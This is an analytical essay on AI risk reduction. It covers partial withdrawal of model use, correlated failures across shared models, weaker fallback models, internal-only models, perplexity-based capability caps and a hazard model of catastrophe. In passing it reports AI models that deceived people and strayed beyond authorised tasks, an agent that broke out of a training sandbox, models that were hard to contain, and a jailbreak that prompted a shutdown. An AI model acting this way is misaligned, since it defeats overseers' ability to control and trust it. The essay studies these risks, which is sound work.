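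Anthropic's loss was modest. In the last full week of June, it handled 5.6 trillion tokens, about 15% less than the roughly 6.6 trillion it would have handled at its launch-week share. Measured against its share in the week before the launch, the shortfall was about 8%. Some users of Fable 5 may have moved to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Nobody has published how much of Anthropic's traffic Fable 5 carried, so these figures cannot show what share of the withdrawn use moved to competitors.

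Many users would have switched without any withdrawal. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed an earlier OpenRouter report, found that most models lose 60 to 70% of their users within a month. Chinese models had also led OpenRouter for 30 consecutive weeks by 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Their lead therefore began around the start of May, more than a month before the withdrawal.

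Uncertainty about future access may displace users even after access returns. In July, Willison thought OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable 5 would stay available on Anthropic's subscription plans. However, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that the habits and expectations people develop around a particular model may not carry over to a substitute. Displacement is therefore likely to be lower among people attached to one chatbot than among OpenRouter's customers, who can change models easily.

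### Open-weight models as the destination

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest destination to control, and their use has grown quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share of the platform's tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three quarters of the spending. An order covering only closed models would therefore affect most of this market if exposure is measured in money, but less than a quarter if it is measured in tokens.

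How much risk moves with the users depends on how far these models lag behind. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, wrote in June that leading US models still had a significant technological lead. A weaker replacement may be less dangerous per use, as in the two-developer example, or more dangerous if users remove its safeguards. The lag can also be small in the skill that worries a supervisor. In a test by the security company Semgrep, cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 scored higher at detecting software vulnerabilities than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

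Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) can shorten the lag. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had already denied distillation in July, according to Timewell, a Japanese company blog. If distillation explains part of the rivals' progress, withdrawing a strong model early has a second benefit, because rivals can collect fewer of its outputs. Withdrawing it late achieves less, because they keep the outputs they have already collected.

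### Systems that fail together

Adding 0.6% and 0.4% treats the two developers' catastrophes as separate events. But many AI products run on the same underlying model and may share its flaws. Suppose the second developer's system fails only in years when the first's also fails. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 0.6% instead of 1%, and withdrawing the second system completely would not lower it.

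The total is lower, but the failures now happen together, which can be much worse. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, and society can cope with two failures in the same year but not three. The table shows how the result depends on the number of underlying models, assuming that models fail independently and that when a model fails, every developer using it fails too.

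| Underlying models | Yearly chance of three or more failures |
|---|---|
| Ten, one for each developer | 0.011% |
| Five, each used by two developers | 0.1% |
| One, used by all ten | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in every row. A supervisor that looked only at the average, or at each developer separately, would see no difference between the rows.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop this point for AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work in the US Federal Reserve system but do not write on its behalf. They prove within their model that if many agents share a foundation model, the group's expected shortfall has a floor that adding agents cannot lower. They advise limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

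That advice can conflict with a withdrawal order. In the two-developer example, the first developer's complete withdrawal leaves every remaining user dependent on the second developer. If its model has a hidden flaw, the order has made that flaw more damaging.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe how one attack can worsen several factors at once. It can make an agent more likely to act harmfully, extend what the agent can reach and make the damage harder to undo. In their simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the factors' averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of all episodes but in 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures show only how strong such an effect could be.

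Agents that use different models can still be linked in other ways, because agents increasingly read one another's output and call one another as tools. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can fail together even without a common model if they defer to each other more under stress. A compromised agent might also persuade others to take harmful actions.

The choice of replacement can create correlation too. Hlavinová and colleagues found that if their two banks sold everything and bought eligible assets whose correlation was above about 0.24, the system was no longer acceptable. Some partial sales still left the system acceptable at a correlation of 0.4. Developers who all moved their withdrawn use to the same replacement model would take a similar risk.

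### Who would choose the fractions

A supervisor still has to choose one vector from the acceptable set. Hlavinová and colleagues suggest minimizing the sum of the fractions, or a weighted sum if some positions matter more than others. In their symmetric network of two banks, equal sales gave the smallest sum. The two AI developers have different risks, so the choice of rule changes how much each must scale back. The table does not account for displacement.

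| Rule | First developer withdraws | Second developer withdraws | Share of all use withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction for both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half of the risk limit for each | 58% | 37.5% | 48% |
| Least total use withdrawn | 83% | 0% | 42% |
| Least value lost, if the first's uses are worth twice as much | 17% | 100% | 58% |

The last two rules give opposite results because they treat each unit of risk differently. Withdrawing the first developer's use removes 1.5 times as much risk per query, so that developer should bear most of the cut unless its queries are more than 1.5 times as valuable. Each developer would argue for the rule that favours it, and Hlavinová and colleagues leave open how to design fair rules.

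The developers are unlikely to find a good vector by themselves. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, separate firms spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. With a shared limit, each AI developer also has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first, and it may gain the other's customers by waiting.

A bank supervisor can examine the books of all the banks it regulates, test them against the same crisis scenario and set capital requirements for each. An AI supervisor would need comparable estimates of every developer's risk, estimates of how many users would switch and where they would go, and the power to set a different limit for each company.

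Governments have so far shown that they can force a complete withdrawal. *Fables Return and Fallout*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model. The order used export controls and applied only to one company's models. The US government could have extended the order to OpenAI or Google, but it had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2 from people who had already downloaded it.

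## Lowering capability: fallback models, withheld models and proposed limits

A developer can also keep all its users and give them a less capable system. Anthropic has done this for a small share of Fable 5's use since launching the model in June 2026.

### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 answers most requests itself, but its safeguards pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* says that users see a message when the weaker model is answering.

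This fallback is the closest practical counterpart to reinvesting in an eligible asset, because the withdrawn queries go to a safer model and users still get an answer. At the launch, Anthropic said the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests because the company had set them cautiously. The share of queries affected is probably much smaller. If a typical session has 20 queries and an affected session sends only one of them to Opus 4.8, then 5% of sessions amounts to 0.25% of queries.

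The safeguards choose requests by topic, so they can lower the risk by a much larger percentage than the share of use they affect. Suppose they catch 90% of the dangerous requests, and the weaker model is a tenth as likely to give dangerous help with those. The missed requests then leave 10% of the original risk and the caught ones leave 9%, for a total of 19%. The missed requests make up more than half of that, so a better filter would help more than a weaker fallback model. Attackers will also look for wordings that the filter misses, as someone apparently did in the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown.

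The fallback model is not much weaker in general. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 scored only four points above Opus 4.8 on an index of overall intelligence by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The real gap may be larger, because Fable 5 was tested with its fallback on. A small gap helps users who are switched to the weaker model by mistake. Whether the fallback is safe enough depends on how the two models compare on dangerous tasks, which an overall index does not measure.

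Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. If 2% of sessions triggered the biology safeguards before, 0.3% would now. The risk stays the same only if every request that Fable 5 now answers itself is harmless.

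A fallback lowers the capability that reaches the user, but the stronger model still exists. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their November successors, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. A thief who stole the weights would get the full model. A fallback also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while it works on an ordinary request.

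### Models kept inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. For public use, λ was 1. The criterion was all-or-nothing because releasing the model to a tenth as many people would not have changed its test results.

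Two months later, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

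Anthropic is right about this, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In September an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Criminals or foreign governments could also steal an unreleased model's weights. Employees may give an internal model access that no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code or help train the model's successor.

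A small amount of internal use can therefore carry a lot of risk. In the standard example, a billion public uses a year carry a yearly risk of 1%. Suppose the developer's staff also use the model 10 million times a year, and each use is 20 times as dangerous because of their extra access. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. Withdrawing the model from the public completely would then reduce the risk from 1.2% to 0.2%, still twice the 0.1% limit.

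The developer also has to decide how to use the computing capacity it frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. A company that turns customers away could use the freed chips to build a stronger model sooner.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

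Some companies building these models now want limits on capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

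Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text it has not seen in training and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let q_i be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

loss = −(ln q_1 + ln q_2 + … + ln q_n)/n,

and perplexity = e^loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero.

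A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so how well a model predicts text is a good measure of progress. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, the loss.

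The measure's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and are rewarded for doing well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes these drawbacks and includes Kaplan's figures.

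First, loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Second, a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

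OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap at GPT-4's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. Such a cap would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

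Two days before Kaplan's post, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered similar objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They accept that the measure is incomplete, but see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. They also agree that developers could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur. They expect competent auditors to catch a trick this obvious, though subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

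They worry more that developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still favour a limit because it would provide more time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same would hold for the leading companies, but if it did, they would make roughly as much progress in two years under a cap as in one year without it. Developers under a cap would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, so capability could rise faster than this estimate suggests.

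Kaplan does not reject shared limits either. Alongside loss, he proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also called for "other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than they might appear to. Neither company's suggested measures compare models directly with people, although OpenAI's proposed limit concerns how far AI may exceed human ability.

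### What 20% less capability could mean

Cutting use by 20% has a fairly clear meaning once a supervisor has chosen a unit, such as queries or miles, because zero means no use. Capability has no comparable zero, so a 20% cut in capability can mean very different things.

If a model has a loss of 0.8, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5, making its loss 20% worse would raise it to 0.96, almost back to GPT-3.5's level. Giving up 20% of the improvement since GPT-3.5 would raise it only to about 0.84. Some of the loss is also unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where this floor is. The fall from 0.99 to 0.8 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but just over a quarter if it were 0.3.

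Capability scores have the same problem. A score 20% below o3's 149 is about 119, which is lower than GPT-4o's. The zero point of such an index is a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the models unchanged but raise o3's score to 249. A 20% cut would then take it to 199, which is 99 on the original scale instead of 119.

Even a good capability scale would not show how dangerous a model is at each score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly at some score, most of the benefit of lowering capability comes when the model drops below that score. Suppose a model scores 160, and models above 140 carry a yearly catastrophic risk of 1% while weaker ones carry almost none. Lowering the score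 by 10%, to 144, would leave the risk at 1%, while lowering it by 15%, to 136, would remove nearly all of it.

In practice a supervisor would not know the threshold. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 130 and 160, lowering the score to 145 would halve the estimated risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The estimate falls gradually as the score is lowered, but any given reduction either removes the danger or does nothing, and the supervisor cannot tell which. To cut the estimated risk to 0.1%, the developer would have to lower the score to 133, near the bottom of the range.

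Capability is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour. If the newer model is at least as capable, any capability limit that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra would have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra too.

Fallback models avoid the problem of scale because they mix two existing systems. The developer can send 20% of requests to a weaker model instead of making one model 20% less capable, so the fraction applies to use, as λ does.

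### Risk from having a capability and risk from gaining it

A limit on capability affects some risks that a cut in use cannot reach. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two in a model of one developer. The model covers a period of 18 months at full speed, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts in general. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its rate per month, if it has not happened yet, is

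hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk, which accrues each month the developer stays at a given level of capability. Gan attributes this risk to the repeated opportunities for a model in use to act against its developers' intentions or for people to misuse it. The step risk, k, comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. The speed of those gains is v. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

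Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's main scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Half of H is state risk and half is step risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the results as consequences of such judgments, not as estimates of the real danger. Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability.

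Slowing down does not automatically reduce risk. Suppose the developer takes twice as long to gain the same capabilities but learns nothing more about safety. The state risk doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, the step risk stays at 0.69, and P rises from 75% to 87.5%. If the developer instead learned enough in the extra time to halve the hazard throughout, P would fall to about 65%.

Cutting deployment can reduce only the state risk. Even if a cut eliminated the state risk, with development and safety knowledge unchanged, the step risk would still leave a 50% probability of catastrophe in the main scenario and about 13% in the milder one. Withdrawing a model from the public would reduce the risk by less, because internal use also contributes to the state risk. To reduce the step risk, a developer has to gain less capability or learn more about safety before each gain.

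In Gan's equation, the hazard does not depend on the number of customers, so serving fewer of them helps only if the developer spends the freed compute on safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Gan supposes that a regulator allows customers to lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would receive during the 18 months. If the shares stay constant, this limit allows the developer to raise safety research to about 15% of compute and reduce the customers' share to about 35%.

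The withdrawn fraction is about 22%, measured in customers' compute. In one respect, this approach is closer to the intrinsic risk measure than a fallback model is, because the developer invests the proceeds in something that protects the rest of the position. Customers lose only 11.5% of the value because Gan assumes that the last units of compute are worth less to them than the first.

The developer does better if it uses more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything later. With the same 11.5% budget, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Gan tested rules that could also cut capability research, and the best of them lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

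Whether to cut customers' compute or capability research depends on what happens after the 18 months. If customers can then use all the compute that capability research no longer needs, delaying that moment harms them more than taking some of their compute now. Otherwise, cutting capability research does less harm. The choice changes at a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

Scaling back deployment would be the wrong first step, however, for a company that already spends most of its compute on research. Above a research share of 64%, cutting capability research is the cheaper option even if customers could use all the compute this frees. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers.

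These results depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a judgment taken from the same worked example. If safety research achieved less, moving compute to it would reduce the risk by less. Even with these favourable assumptions, a 51% risk would exceed every numerical limit that other industries use.

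Anthropic has begun to slow its capability gains. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In Gan's terms, these delays reduce the step risk only through what the company learns during them, and two weeks gives it little time to learn.

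### Risk over many years

State risk continues for as long as a dangerous model remains in use. Gan's main scenario counts it only until the end of the development period, on the assumption that AI still under human control by then could help to keep its successors safe. Without such an ending, small risks accumulate. If the risk is 0.1% every year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a century is

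1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The intrinsic risk measure compares today with a single later date, T, so a supervisor who applies it to AI has to choose that date. For example, a system with a constant yearly risk of 0.1% meets a limit of 0.1% per year with no withdrawal. Under a limit of 1% per century, the developer must withdraw about 90% of the system's use, if risk falls in proportion to use.

The answer also depends on whether the yearly risk stays constant. If better safeguards halved it every ten years, the total risk over the century would be about 1.5% instead of 9.5%, and withdrawing about a third would meet the 1% limit. If each new model doubled the risk instead, a fraction calculated from the first year's risk would soon be too small.
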